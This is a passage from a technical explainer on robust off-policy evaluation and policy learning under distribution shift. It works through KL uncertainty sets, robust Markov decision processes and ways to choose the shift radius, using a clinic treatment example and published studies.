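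The theory assumes overlap for every action, bounded rewards and no unmeasured confounding. It also requires the probability of the lowest possible reward to stay below $e^{-\delta}$ in every context, or about 83% for $\delta=0.192$. If 90% of the treated patients in some group failed to recover, the adversary could make all of them fail, and the theory would no longer apply.

For policy learning, Wang and colleagues obtain regret of order $n^{-1/2}$ and prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Unlike the theory for factored sets, their result covers continuous contexts and infinitely many policies. To keep computation manageable, they fit $\alpha$ and $\eta$ once for each action instead of once for each policy.

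They compared their method with a joint-ball method in a simulation with five context features and three actions. The table shows the results for logs of 7,500 and 19,500 records at a radius of 0.1. The theoretical worst case is an estimate of $V_\delta$. The other measure is the lowest average reward across 100 test sets, for which they shifted the reward distributions in random directions by the same KL distance.

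| Measure | Records | Learned for reward drift only | Learned for a joint shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical worst case | 7,500 | 0.158 | 0.055 |
| Theoretical worst case | 19,500 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| Lowest of 100 random shifts | 7,500 | 0.208 | 0.188 |
| Lowest of 100 random shifts | 19,500 | 0.217 | 0.202 |

The theoretical worst case favours the new method because the method maximizes that quantity. Its advantage on this measure is about 0.1, but it falls to between 0.015 and 0.02 under the random shifts, which are closer to what might happen in a deployment. In a French experiment on job counselling, where the policy chose between a public and a private programme, the method again learned policies with a higher worst-case value, but that test used only the theoretical measure.

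Wang and colleagues recommend their method when the analyst sees little or no change in the contexts and wants protection against drift. They also describe an extension for measurable changes in the contexts. In the clinic example, if the hospital sends its register, the analyst can use the true 40/60 mix and needs a radius only for the recovery rates.

### How the restriction changes the ranking

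The choice of which parts of the environment may change can affect which policy looks best. The table compares "treat everyone" with the rival treatment from the joint-ball example, under which 65% of patients in each group recover.

| What may change | "Treat everyone" | Rival treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix only, radius 0.192 | 0.560 | 0.650 |
| Recovery rates only, radius 0.192 in each group | 0.402 | 0.345 |
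| Both, one joint radius of 0.192 | 0.378 | 0.345 |
| Both, radius 0.192 for the mix and 0.01 for the rates | 0.496 | 0.582 |

As before, the joint ball ranks the treatments incorrectly for the 40/60 hospital, while the sets that focus on the patient mix rank them correctly. The rival is unaffected by a change in the mix because it works equally well in both groups. If recovery rates might fall far, that advantage no longer decides the ranking. The expert's judgement about the source of the shift therefore matters as much here as the size of the radius.

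### When the expert is wrong

Suppose the expert tells the analyst that only the proportions of men and women may change, and that sex is unrelated to both the patient's group and recovery. Then $m(z)$ is 0.68 for both men and women, so the worst-case value is 0.68 for every cap $\kappa$. The true value at the 40/60 hospital is 0.56. Raising $\kappa$ from 2 to 10 wouldn't help, because the set doesn't allow the proportions of the patient groups to change.

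The bound can also fail when the expert names the right variable but rewards drift. If group B's recovery rate halves, as in the earlier example, the true value is 0.44, below the guaranteed 0.56. The bound never falls below 0.40, even if the analyst allows any mix of the two groups, so every guarantee of this kind would be false if a drug-resistant infection cut the true value to 0.30.

Holding the contexts fixed carries the opposite risk. With a radius of 0.01 for the recovery rates in each group and no change in the mix, the worst-case value is about 0.62. The value at the 40/60 hospital is lower than that, even if the treatment works equally well at the hospital and the clinic. The hospital's patient register would at least show that the mix is different.

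A restricted bound should therefore include its condition, as in "at least 0.56 if only the patient mix changes". *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits claims of robustness in a similar way. When the source of a shift is known, the claims should cover only the changes that the evaluation included. People who see only a drop in performance, without knowing its source, can't claim robustness to a particular kind of change.

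A joint set avoids some of these failures, but its caution can also lead to rejecting a better treatment. Suppose 50% of the hospital's patients recover under its current treatment, and it adopts a new one only if the guaranteed recovery rate is above 50%. The hospital would adopt "treat everyone" under the restricted bound of 0.56 but refuse it under the joint bound of 0.378. Refusing leads to 6 fewer recoveries per 100 patients than adopting if only the mix differs, but 6 more if group B's recovery rate has also fallen to 0.2.

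If these are the only two possibilities, adopting is better on average whenever the probability of the drift is below one half. A hospital that considers harm from a new treatment worse than missing an equal benefit would want a lower probability before adopting. Neither bound includes this probability, so the hospital has to estimate it another way, for example by asking doctors who know why group B might respond differently or by running a small pilot in that group.

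## When decisions follow one another and the dynamics may change

Many treatments involve a series of decisions. The clinic may see a patient every month and decide each time whether to continue a drug, and each decision affects the patient's condition at the next visit. A new environment can change not only which patients arrive but also how their conditions develop.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the patient is in a state $s$, the policy picks an action $a$, and a reward $r(s,a)$ follows. The patient then moves to a new state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. These transition probabilities are the dynamics of the environment.

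A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight, so a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ times its size. The policy's value in state $s$ is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state:

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

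Suppose that, under the evaluated policy, a stable patient stays stable for another month with probability 0.9 and otherwise relapses permanently. Each stable month earns a reward of 1, and $\gamma=0.95$. The value for a stable patient then satisfies $V=1+0.95\times0.9\,V$, which gives 6.90.

### When the new dynamics are known

An analyst who knows the target's transition probabilities, or can estimate them, can evaluate the policy by putting them into the Bellman equation. At a hospital where the monthly probability of staying stable is 0.85, the policy's value is 5.19. That probability is less than 6% below the clinic's, but the value is 25% lower because a patient who relapses also loses all later rewards.

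Errors in the estimated dynamics grow in the same way. An estimate of 0.86 instead of 0.85 makes the value 5% too high. As with one-step decisions, the target's records must also include the actions the policy takes.

The alternative is to reweight the logged histories. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) does this for simulators whose transition probabilities the user can't change. A history's weight is the product, over its steps, of the ratio of the target's transition probability to the simulator's. In the example, a patient who stays stable for ten months gets weight $(0.85/0.9)^{10}=0.56$, while one who relapses in the first month gets $0.15/0.10=1.5$. The policy weights also multiply over the steps, so long histories can have extreme weights.

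*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists an alternative that weights each step by how common its state and action are at that stage. With these weights, the error doesn't necessarily grow exponentially with the number of steps. This works even if the transition probabilities differ between the first and sixth months of treatment, because the log contains patients in both months. It doesn't by itself correct for future changes that make the sixth month go differently than it did in the log.

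With continuous states, the analyst can't estimate transition probabilities by counting. In *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity*, Bhattacharyya, Chakrabarty and Banerjee (2026) compare pairs of candidate transition models on the logged data. They choose the model that does best in its least favorable comparison, with a penalty for complexity.

"Without stationarity" means the mix of states, actions and contexts may drift during data collection, but the transition probabilities given all three must stay the same. If a recorded context such as the season drives the change, the analyst could enter the future season into the fitted model, but the accuracy guarantee covers only contexts like those in the log. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use their model to choose low-cost actions, not to evaluate a given policy.

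### When only part of the shift is known

Sometimes the analyst knows only one or two facts about the target, such as its patients' average age. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, choose the distribution closest to the log that agrees with those facts:

$$P_f=\arg\min_{Q:\ \mathbb E_Q[\psi]\in E}D(Q\,\|\,P).$$

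Here $\psi$ is the quantity the analyst knows something about, $E$ is the range in which its average lies, and $D$ is the KL divergence.

Suppose the clinic's records come in equal thirds from patients aged 40, 50 and 60. Their average monthly rewards are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so the overall average is 0.667. If the average age at the new hospital is 55, the closest distribution has 11.6% of records at age 40, 26.8% at 50 and 61.6% at 60, which lowers the estimate to 0.588.

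This is a best guess rather than a bound. Other age distributions with an average of 55 give values between 0.575 and 0.600. Sutter and colleagues justify the choice with a theorem that a large sample from the old environment, if its average age happened to be 55, would probably have nearly this age distribution. A real hospital's patients aren't a random sample from the clinic, so the theorem makes the guess reasonable but doesn't show it is right.

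The second step guards against sampling error. Sutter and colleagues place a KL ball of radius $r$ around the adjusted log, keep only the distributions that agree with the known facts, and report the worst average cost. With $N$ independent records and $k$ possible costs, the true cost exceeds this bound with probability at most

$$(N+1)^k e^{-rN}.$$

(For decision processes, the paper prints $k$ as the number of states plus the number of actions. Each state-action pair can have its own cost, so $k$ can be as large as their product.)

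They tested the method on an inventory problem with up to 400 records and 1,000 repetitions. At small radii, its estimates were more accurate and less variable than those from ordinary and capped policy weighting. But at the radii they used, 0.0001 and 0.01, the formula above gives a number greater than 1, so it provides no guarantee. The test also assumed that the dynamics were known and that only the policy differed between the log and the target. Since the method needs only the frequencies of states and actions, an analyst could compute these under new dynamics instead, but the experiment did not test this.

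The radius $r$ allows for sampling error, so it can shrink as the log grows. With 100 logged months, the 95% margin of error for the probability of 0.9 is about 0.06, and with 10,000 it is about 0.006. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that research on robust decision processes often addresses this kind of uncertainty. An allowance for real change does not shrink as the log grows, because no amount of clinic data can rule out a fall in the probability to 0.85 at the new hospital.

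### The robust Bellman equation

For an unknown shift, the analyst assigns each state and action a set $\mathcal U(s,a)$ of possible next-state distributions. The worst-case value then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{P'\in\,\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P'(s')\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

To see why, suppose an adversary picks the next-state distribution for one state and action. If this choice doesn't restrict its other choices, the adversary can still give every later state its lowest possible value, so it only needs to pick the distribution under which the average of those values is lowest.

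The analyst can solve the equation by starting with $V=0$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.95$, less than 1% of the initial error remains after 100 rounds. In the patient example, if the monthly probability may lie between 0.85 and 0.95, the worst-case value is 5.19, the solution of $V=1+0.95\times0.85\,V$.

The derivation depends on rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary may choose the worst case separately for each state and action. Singh and colleagues define it as a Cartesian product, which means the overall uncertainty set contains every combination of the individual choices.

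Some of these combinations may be impossible in reality. Suppose patients spend a month in one ward and then a month in another, and stay stable with probability 0.9 in each. The new hospital may move nurses between the wards, which lowers one probability to 0.85 and raises the other to 0.95. The chance of staying stable in both wards is then $0.85\times0.95\approx0.808$, compared with 0.81 before. A rectangular set also allows 0.85 in both wards, which gives 0.72, although the hospital can't understaff both wards at once.

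*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026), which is about learning policies, makes the same criticism of rectangular sets in problems with many variables. However, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, cite a proof that without rectangularity, evaluating even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof allows a weaker version of rectangularity, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but must make one joint choice for all the actions there.

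If the set isn't rectangular, the robust Bellman equation still gives a valid lower bound, but the bound may be too low because the equation takes the worst case over the larger set that contains all the combinations, as with the two wards.

### How pessimism compounds

A small change at each step can have a large effect over many steps. The table shows a patient's chance of staying stable for ten months when the monthly chance is normally 0.9 but may fall to 0.85 in some months.

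| Months that may get worse | Chance of staying stable for ten months |
|---|---|
| None | 0.349 |
| One | 0.329 |
| Three | 0.294 |
| All ten | 0.197 |

A fall in the monthly chance from 0.9 to 0.85 has a KL divergence of only 0.012. An analyst who sets a radius of 0.012 for every month therefore allows for a 44% drop in the ten-month chance.

If the danger is a single bad month, such as a strike, the bound of 0.197 is far too low. The robust Bellman equation doesn't by itself limit the number of bad months, because the adversary can choose the worst case every month. The analyst can add a limit by adding to the state the number of bad months the adversary has left. That number falls by one with each bad month, and the same equation applies to the enlarged state.

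### Changing only some features of the state

Singh and colleagues extend their restricted sets to sequences of decisions by splitting each state into two groups of features. The distribution of $s^1$ may shift given the previous state and action, while $s^2$ keeps its logged distribution given the previous state, the action and the new $s^1$. Rewards don't change either. Each update averages over the stable features first and then looks for the worst case in the others:

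$$\inf_{\nu}\ \sum_{s^1}\nu(s^1)\sum_{s^2}P(s^2\mid s,a,s^1)\,V(s^1,s^2),$$

where $\nu$ ranges over the allowed distributions of the next $s^1$.

Suppose 20% of stable patients catch an infection in any month. Infected patients stay stable with probability 0.7 and uninfected patients with probability 0.95, so the overall monthly probability of staying stable is still 0.9. If the joint ratio is capped at 1.5, the relapse rate can rise from 0.10 to 0.15, which lowers the chance of staying stable for ten months to 0.197. If only the infection rate may change, it can rise to 30% under the same cap, which lowers the monthly probability to 0.875 and the ten-month chance to 0.263.

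To apply the method, the analyst estimates the transition probabilities by counting and then iterates the robust equation. For KL sets, Singh and colleagues state that with at least $n$ samples of every state and action, the estimation error is at most of order

$$\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}\,|S|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|S|^2|A|/\alpha)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\alpha$. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward.

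The printed proof doesn't establish this bound. It adds $\sqrt{2\delta}$ to the error in the transition probabilities, but the theorem omits this term, which doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. With $\delta=0.012$, $\gamma=0.95$ and rewards of at most 1, the term alone would add about 59 to the bound, although no policy can have a value above 20. A better proof might remove the term. The theorem also doesn't cover the experiments, which use a ratio cap instead of KL sets.

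Singh and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In the first, a cliff-walking task, an agent moves at random on a six-by-six grid, losing 1 point per step and 100 when it falls off the cliff. It sometimes slips toward the cliff, and the chance of slipping may change. The state also includes a random number that doesn't affect movement and only slightly affects the reward. The restricted method lets only the movement change, while the joint method lets the random number change as well.

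The second is the sepsis simulator described earlier, with a reward of 1 for discharge and −1 for death. In this simulator, the restricted method lets only the patients' glucose dynamics change. The table shows average estimates over ten runs.

| Simulation | Ratio cap | Ordinary | Joint set | Restricted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking | 1.25 | −1136 | −1222 | −1191 |
| Cliff walking | 2.5 | −1136 | −1448 | −1416 |
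| Sepsis | 1.25 | −0.037 | −0.939 | −0.662 |

In cliff walking, the restriction raises the bound by about 31 points under either cap. That removes more than a third of the joint method's loss at a cap of 1.25, but only a tenth at 2.5. Most of the loss comes from changes in movement, which both methods allow.

The sepsis bounds are much lower than the ordinary estimate. The joint bound of −0.939 is close to the value the policy would have if every patient died. The cap of 1.25 compounds because it applies at every step, so over 20 steps a particular patient history could become up to $1.25^{20}\approx87$ times as common. Even the restricted bound is low enough that a hospital would probably reject the policy.

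Neither simulation compared the bounds with the policy's true value under changed dynamics, so the results show that restricting the shift makes the bound less pessimistic, but not how close either bound is to that value. The sepsis data came from the evaluated policy itself, so that test involved no correction for a change of policy.

### Evaluation with many or continuous states

Counting transitions fails when most states appear only once. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, replace the counts with fitted models. They assume that each transition's probability stays between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$ times its value in the log. The analyst can choose a different $\Lambda$ for each state and action, and set it to 1 where the dynamics shouldn't change.

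Under this limit, the worst-case average of the next state's value $v(s')$ has a simple form:

$$\frac1\Lambda\,\mathbb E[v(s')]+\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)\times\big(\text{average of the lowest }\tfrac{1}{1+\Lambda}\text{ of }v(s')\big).$$

Every next state keeps at least $1/\Lambda$ of its logged probability, and the adversary moves the remaining probability to the worst states. For the stable patient with $\Lambda=1.5$, the average under the logged probabilities is $0.9V$. The worst 40% of outcomes are the 10% in which the patient relapses and 30% in which the patient stays stable, and they average $0.75V$. The formula gives $\frac23\times0.9V+\frac13\times0.75V=0.85V$, the same as lowering the monthly probability of staying stable to 0.85.

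The estimator needs three fitted functions:

- $F(s,a)$ is the worst-case value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The analyst fits it by applying the robust Bellman equation repeatedly, with a regression in each round.
- $b(s,a)$ is the threshold below which a next state belongs to the worst $1/(1+\Lambda)$.
- $\omega(s,a)$ is how common a state and action are in the worst-case environment under the evaluated policy, relative to the log.

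The estimate starts from the average of $F$ over initial states and corrects it with weighted errors from the log, much as the doubly robust estimator does for one-step decisions. The weights $\omega$ matter even if the log came from the evaluated policy. In the patient example, stable months make up 34% of discounted time under the logged dynamics but 26% in the worst case, so each stable month gets weight 0.75.

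Earlier methods used only $F$, so any error in it passed directly into the bound. With the correction, the estimate has an ordinary confidence interval and the lowest possible large-sample variance even if the three functions converge slowly. The bound is also sharp, meaning that no tighter bound follows from the logged transitions and $\Lambda$ alone. If the analyst gets some of the functions wrong, the bound may become looser but remains valid in large samples. Bennett and colleagues support these claims with proofs and simulations, but the proofs and simulations don't show how to choose $\Lambda$ for a real deployment.

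The same limit can allow for unmeasured confounding if the hidden factors are drawn again at every step. A lasting factor such as a patient's genes breaks that assumption, and the factor's effect on the value can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Li and colleagues address another difficulty, which arises with fitted models. A robust Bellman update reduces the largest error over all states, but a regression reduces the average squared error, so alternating between them can make the estimates diverge, even with a linear model, unless the model can represent the values exactly. One earlier guarantee required every transition to be less than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as in a reference environment. At $\gamma=0.95$ this cap is about 1.05, which would rule out the example with $\Lambda=1.5$.

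Li and colleagues avoid this requirement by building the uncertainty set from a few complete models of the environment. For a warehouse, these might describe low, normal and peak demand. In each state, the adversary can choose any mixture of these models. The method estimates a fixed policy's worst-case value to within $\epsilon$, apart from the error of the linear approximation. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many.

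The method has to draw samples from every model, so it suits a company with a simulator for each demand level, but not one with only a log from a single environment. The bound may still be too pessimistic if demand doesn't depend on stock, because the adversary can choose low demand whenever the warehouse is full and peak demand whenever it is empty.

### Learning a policy under changed dynamics

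To learn a policy instead of evaluating one, the analyst replaces the average over the policy's actions in the robust Bellman equation with a maximum over all actions. Li and colleagues do this in a separate algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

Learning also requires data on states and actions that the current policy may rarely reach. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that can interact only with the training environment. A state that is almost impossible to reach there may be common after deployment. The supremal visitation ratio measures this problem by comparing how often states occur under the deployment and training dynamics. If the ratio is unbounded, the amount of interaction needed can grow exponentially.

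Their results concern learning, but states that are rare in a log also make evaluation less precise, as rare patient groups do with one-step decisions. A learner with access to the training environment can try to visit such states more often, but an analyst with a fixed log has to accept a wide confidence interval or collect more records.

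## Setting the size of the shift and checking the choice

For "treat everyone", the guaranteed recovery rate is 0.613 at a joint radius of 0.01 and 0.378 at a radius of 0.192. The clinic's 1,000 records are equally compatible with both radii, because the radius describes how far some other environment lies from the log. More records make the estimate of the worst-case value more precise at every radius, but they don't help choose the radius.

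Choosing the radius requires information from outside the log, such as data from other environments, a budget, or a minimum acceptable value. Splitting the log at random doesn't help because both halves come from the same environment. The measured distance between them shrinks toward 0 as the log grows, so an analyst who used it to tune the radius would end up with ordinary OPE.

The radius matters more for evaluating a policy than for learning one. In a simulation by Blanchet and colleagues, a policy learned with a radius of 0.2 had a higher worst-case value than an ordinary policy at every test radius from 0.02 to 0.4, so one radius was enough for learning. But its worst-case value fell from 0.216 to 0.065 over that range, so anyone who reports such a value as a guarantee has to justify the radius used to compute it.

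### Measuring distances between past environments

An analyst with data from several environments can use the distances between them to gauge how far away the next one might be. Blanchet and colleagues did this with data from a field experiment on 180,002 voters before Michigan's August 2006 primary. Each household received either no letter or one of four letters that put increasing social pressure on people to vote. The probability was 10/18 for no letter and 2/18 for each letter. The reward was 1 for voting and 0 for not voting, minus a cost between 0.30 and 0.38 that rose with the pressure.

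The voters lived in 101 cities, and the aim was a policy for a city that had contributed no data. To estimate a radius, Blanchet and colleagues repeated the following steps 100 times on the training cities:

1. Put a random 20% of the cities in one group and the other 80% in another.
2. Sort features such as year of birth into broad ranges, and compute the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of contexts. (Without the ranges, a birth year that appears in only one group could make the divergence infinite.)
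3. Fit a logistic regression of voting in each group, compute the divergence between their predictions in each context, and average it over the contexts of the smaller group.
4. Add the two divergences.

About 90% of the totals were below 0.2, which suggests a radius of 0.2. However, the procedure compares groups of about 20 and 80 cities, and pooling cities evens out their local differences. The policy would run in a single city, which could easily differ more from the rest than a group of 20 does.

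Sampling error has the opposite effect. Suppose two hospitals have identical patient populations, and each sends 200 records that the analyst sorts into 20 equally common groups. The estimated divergence would still average about 0.1. A small sample can therefore produce a large estimated shift where none exists, so the analyst should compare the estimate with estimates from random splits of the same size.

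The clinic's owners can also attach a probability to the radius. If they have measured the distances to nine earlier hospitals and use the largest as the radius, a tenth hospital has at most a 10% chance of lying outside it. This holds only if the tenth is like a random draw from the same pool of hospitals, so it doesn't apply to a hospital that the owners chose because it serves an unusual population.

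To test the learned policies, Blanchet and colleagues left out each city in turn, learned a small decision tree from the other 100, and used IPW to estimate the tree's value in the city left out. The table summarizes the 101 estimates.

| Radius used for learning | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.099 | −0.110 | −0.069 | −0.036 |
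| 0.1 | 0.099 | −0.101 | −0.049 | −0.022 |
| 0.2 | 0.090 | −0.079 | −0.052 | −0.022 |
| 0.3 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.041 | −0.019 |
| 0.4 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.043 | −0.020 |

The robust policies did better than ordinary learning in the worst cities and comparably on average. Blanchet and colleagues read this as protection against unfavourable environments, but part of the improvement may come from how the policies' values were estimated. In one example with a radius of 0.4, the tree sent almost nobody a letter. "No letter" is five times as common in the data as any single letter, so IPW estimates its value more precisely. In a city of average size (about 1,800 voters), the standard error would be about 0.015 for sending nobody a letter and 0.035 for sending everyone the strongest one. In a city of 200 voters, the figures would be 0.04 and 0.10. A policy that avoids letters would therefore have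 less extreme estimates even if its true values were no better.

### Treating the radius as an insurance budget

When the analyst has no data from other environments, Blanchet and colleagues suggest thinking of robustness as insurance. The analyst computes the best achievable worst-case value at a range of radii and subtracts each from the value at radius 0 to get the premium. The analyst then picks the largest radius with an acceptable premium.

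Suppose the clinic can accept a guarantee 0.10 below the current value of 0.68. The joint radius is then 0.022, since the worst-case value at that distance is 0.58. If only the patient mix may change, the same 0.10 drop allows a radius of 0.135, at which group B makes up 55% of patients.

This premium overstates the clinic's loss. If nothing changes, "treat everyone" still cures 68% of patients, whatever guarantee the analyst reports. The clinic loses something only if the analysis leads the owners to choose a different policy. Choosing the rival treatment, which works for 65% of patients in both groups, would lower the cure rate by 3 percentage points in an unchanged environment. But the rival does better wherever group A makes up less than 62.5% of patients, and at the 40/60 hospital it raises the cure rate by 9 percentage points.

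A larger radius may lower a policy's ordinary value only slightly in practice. In the voting data, the ordinary value of the learned policies hardly changed as the radius rose from 0 to 0.4. Mandal also reports that robust learning remained competitive with ordinary learning when the test counties resembled the training counties.

A budget limits how much protection the owners can choose, but they can't use it to work out how much they need. For example, the 40/60 hospital lies at a distance of 0.192, well outside both radii that a budget of 0.10 allows.

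### How large a shift the policy survives

It is often easier to name a minimum acceptable value than a plausible radius. As before, the hospital's current treatment cures 50% of patients, so "treat everyone" has to achieve at least 0.5. If only the patient mix changes, its value falls to 0.5 when group B has grown from 30% to 75% of patients, a KL distance of

$$0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.7}+0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.3}\approx0.43.$$

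If recovery rates may change too, the nearest environment with a value of 0.5 is at a distance of only

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.68}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.32}\approx0.069.$$

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this smallest harmful distance the stability of a system. They compare it to a well-known argument about smoking and lung cancer, which holds that a hidden factor would need to be implausibly strong to explain away the link. Written for rewards instead of costs, and with $c$ as the minimum acceptable value, their formula is

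$$\delta^*(c)=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda c-\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-\lambda y}\big]\Big\}.$$

This inverts the worst-case calculation, with $\lambda$ in the role of $1/\alpha$. To use it for OPE, the analyst estimates the average with self-normalized policy weights, as before. For the clinic, the best $\lambda$ is 0.754. The average there is 0.64, so the formula gives $-0.377+0.446=0.069$. If only the patient mix can change, the group averages 0.8 and 0.4 replace the individual rewards, and the result is 0.43.

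The next table adds the rival treatment and a case where only recovery rates change, by up to the same distance in each group.

| What may change | "Treat everyone" falls to 0.5 at | Rival treatment falls to 0.5 at |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix only | 0.43 | Never |
| Recovery rates only | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| Both, one joint radius | 0.069 | 0.047 |

The rival stays above the minimum under any change in the mix, but less drift is enough to push it below because it starts closer to the minimum. A policy doesn't necessarily fail beyond its survivable distance. For example, "treat everyone" achieves 0.56 at the 40/60 hospital, which is almost three times as far away as the joint limit of 0.069.

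Sampling error also affects these limits. The doubly robust interval for the clinic's current value ran from 0.64 to 0.72, which gives a joint limit between 0.041 and 0.108. Limits for unlikely disasters can be even harder to estimate. For costs that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best possible error with $n$ records shrinks at about $n^{-1/2}$ for a threshold of 2 but only at about $n^{-1/4}$ for a threshold of 4. At the slower rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many records instead of 4. This slowdown comes from rare, very large costs, so it doesn't arise with yes-or-no outcomes.

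Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, put a similar measure on a scale from 0 to 1. Their s-value is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the smallest KL distance at which a chosen quantity becomes zero, so a value near 1 means that a tiny shift can make the quantity zero. They also define a version in which only specified variables shift. If the quantity is the policy's value minus 0.5, "treat everyone" has an s-value of 0.93 for joint shifts and 0.65 for changes in the patient mix.

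Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating values above 0.6 as a warning, which corresponds to distances below 0.51. They base this threshold on experience and say it should depend on the shifts one expects. Both results for the clinic exceed it, although group B would have to grow to 75% of patients before a change in the mix alone caused a failure. The variable-specific version can also identify which facts to collect, which is more useful than the threshold. If the patient group turns out to be the sensitive variable, the hospital may be willing to disclose the percentage of patients in group B even though it won't share its register.

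A low s-value can also make a result look more stable than it is. Gupta and Rothenhäusler apply the measure to Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly the same regression line. The fourth has an s-value of 0, the most stable result possible, even though its slope depends entirely on a single point. Reweighting the data can't move that point, so no environment that reweighting can produce has a slope of zero.

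### Which shifts occur in practice

The "treat everyone" policy can withstand a shift about six times as large when only the patient mix can change as when everything can change, so evidence about which kind of shift usually occurs is very important.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), examined five datasets drawn from the US census, traffic accidents and taxi rides. They trained prediction models in one place or period and tested them in another. They then split each loss of accuracy into a part due to different contexts and a part due to different outcomes given the context. Among 169 pairs of environments in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, changes in outcomes given context accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.)

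| Prediction task | Trained in | Tested in | Loss of accuracy, points | Share due to outcomes given context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Taxi rides | New York | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health coverage | 2010 | 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

The last row is an exception, because the population changed more over the seven years than the outcomes within it did. Liu and colleagues suspect that outcomes given context change so often because tables like these omit important features, such as local economic conditions.

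These results come from prediction models, so they don't directly measure losses in policy value. The 169 pairs were those with large losses, and the results may differ for mild shifts. Still, given these results, it is risky to assume by default that only the contexts will change.

A later version of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that robust learning methods did no better than ordinary ones across 60,000 configurations. The type of model and its settings affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius did. This fits the simulation by Blanchet and colleagues, where the exact radius mattered little for learning. The radius still matters for a guarantee, however, because every increase in the radius lowers the guarantee.

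### Predicting drift from the change in contexts

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) studied treatment effects instead of prediction accuracy. They used two projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same psychology experiments, for a total of 680 studies at 65 sites testing 25 hypotheses. For every pair of sites, they used complete data from one, the source, and only the participants' characteristics from the other, the target. They predicted the effect the target would report and compared the prediction with the actual result.

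Correcting for characteristics such as age, gender and political ideology wasn't enough. The 95% prediction intervals contained the target's result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals with no correction. Jin and colleagues cite similar evidence from welfare-to-work experiments, where changes in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

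But the visible shift did help to predict the size of the invisible one. For the contexts, Jin and colleagues take the difference in each feature's average between the sites, divide it by the feature's standard deviation at the source, and combine the results into a root mean square, $t_X$. They measure the remaining drift in standard deviations too, using the part of the outcome that the contexts don't explain. The drift was usually smaller than $t_X$. This suggests the interval

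$$\text{corrected estimate}\;\pm\;t_X\,s,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the unexplained part. In most cases, these intervals reached the intended 95%. Worst-case intervals based on a KL radius did too, but they were much wider.

This is consistent with the finding that drift causes most of the damage. In the clinic, recovery rates have a standard deviation of 0.18 across groups, while individual outcomes vary around those rates with a standard deviation of 0.43. Drift can therefore change the policy's value more than twice as much as a change in contexts of the same standardized size.

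At the 40/60 hospital, the share of group B differs from the clinic's by 0.3, or 0.65 standard deviations. The corrected estimate is 0.56, so the interval is $0.56\pm0.65\times0.43$, or about 0.28 to 0.84. If the clinic also recorded five features that were the same at both sites, $t_X$ would fall to 0.27 and the interval would narrow to between 0.45 and 0.67. If group B's recovery rate has halved, the value is 0.44, which the wide interval includes and the narrow one excludes. An analyst can therefore make the interval look more precise just by adding features that didn't shift.

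Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random influences disturb both contexts and hidden factors. This is plausible when laboratories try to follow the same protocol. They warn against relying on the pattern when recruitment changes, for example from university students to middle-aged people. A drug-resistant infection at one hospital would also break the pattern, because it changes recovery rates without changing the patient register.

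Where the model is plausible, it can also be used to choose a radius for methods that limit shifts in contexts and rewards separately. For small shifts, a drift of $t_X$ standard deviations corresponds to a KL distance of about $t_X^2/2$, so $t_X=0.27$ gives a reward radius of about 0.036.

### Testing the method on a held-out environment

Any of the methods, with or without a radius, can be tested on an environment whose outcomes the analyst already has:

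1. Set aside one past environment, or the latest period of the log.
2. Give the method only what it would have had before a deployment there. For a new hospital, that might be the patient register without any rewards.
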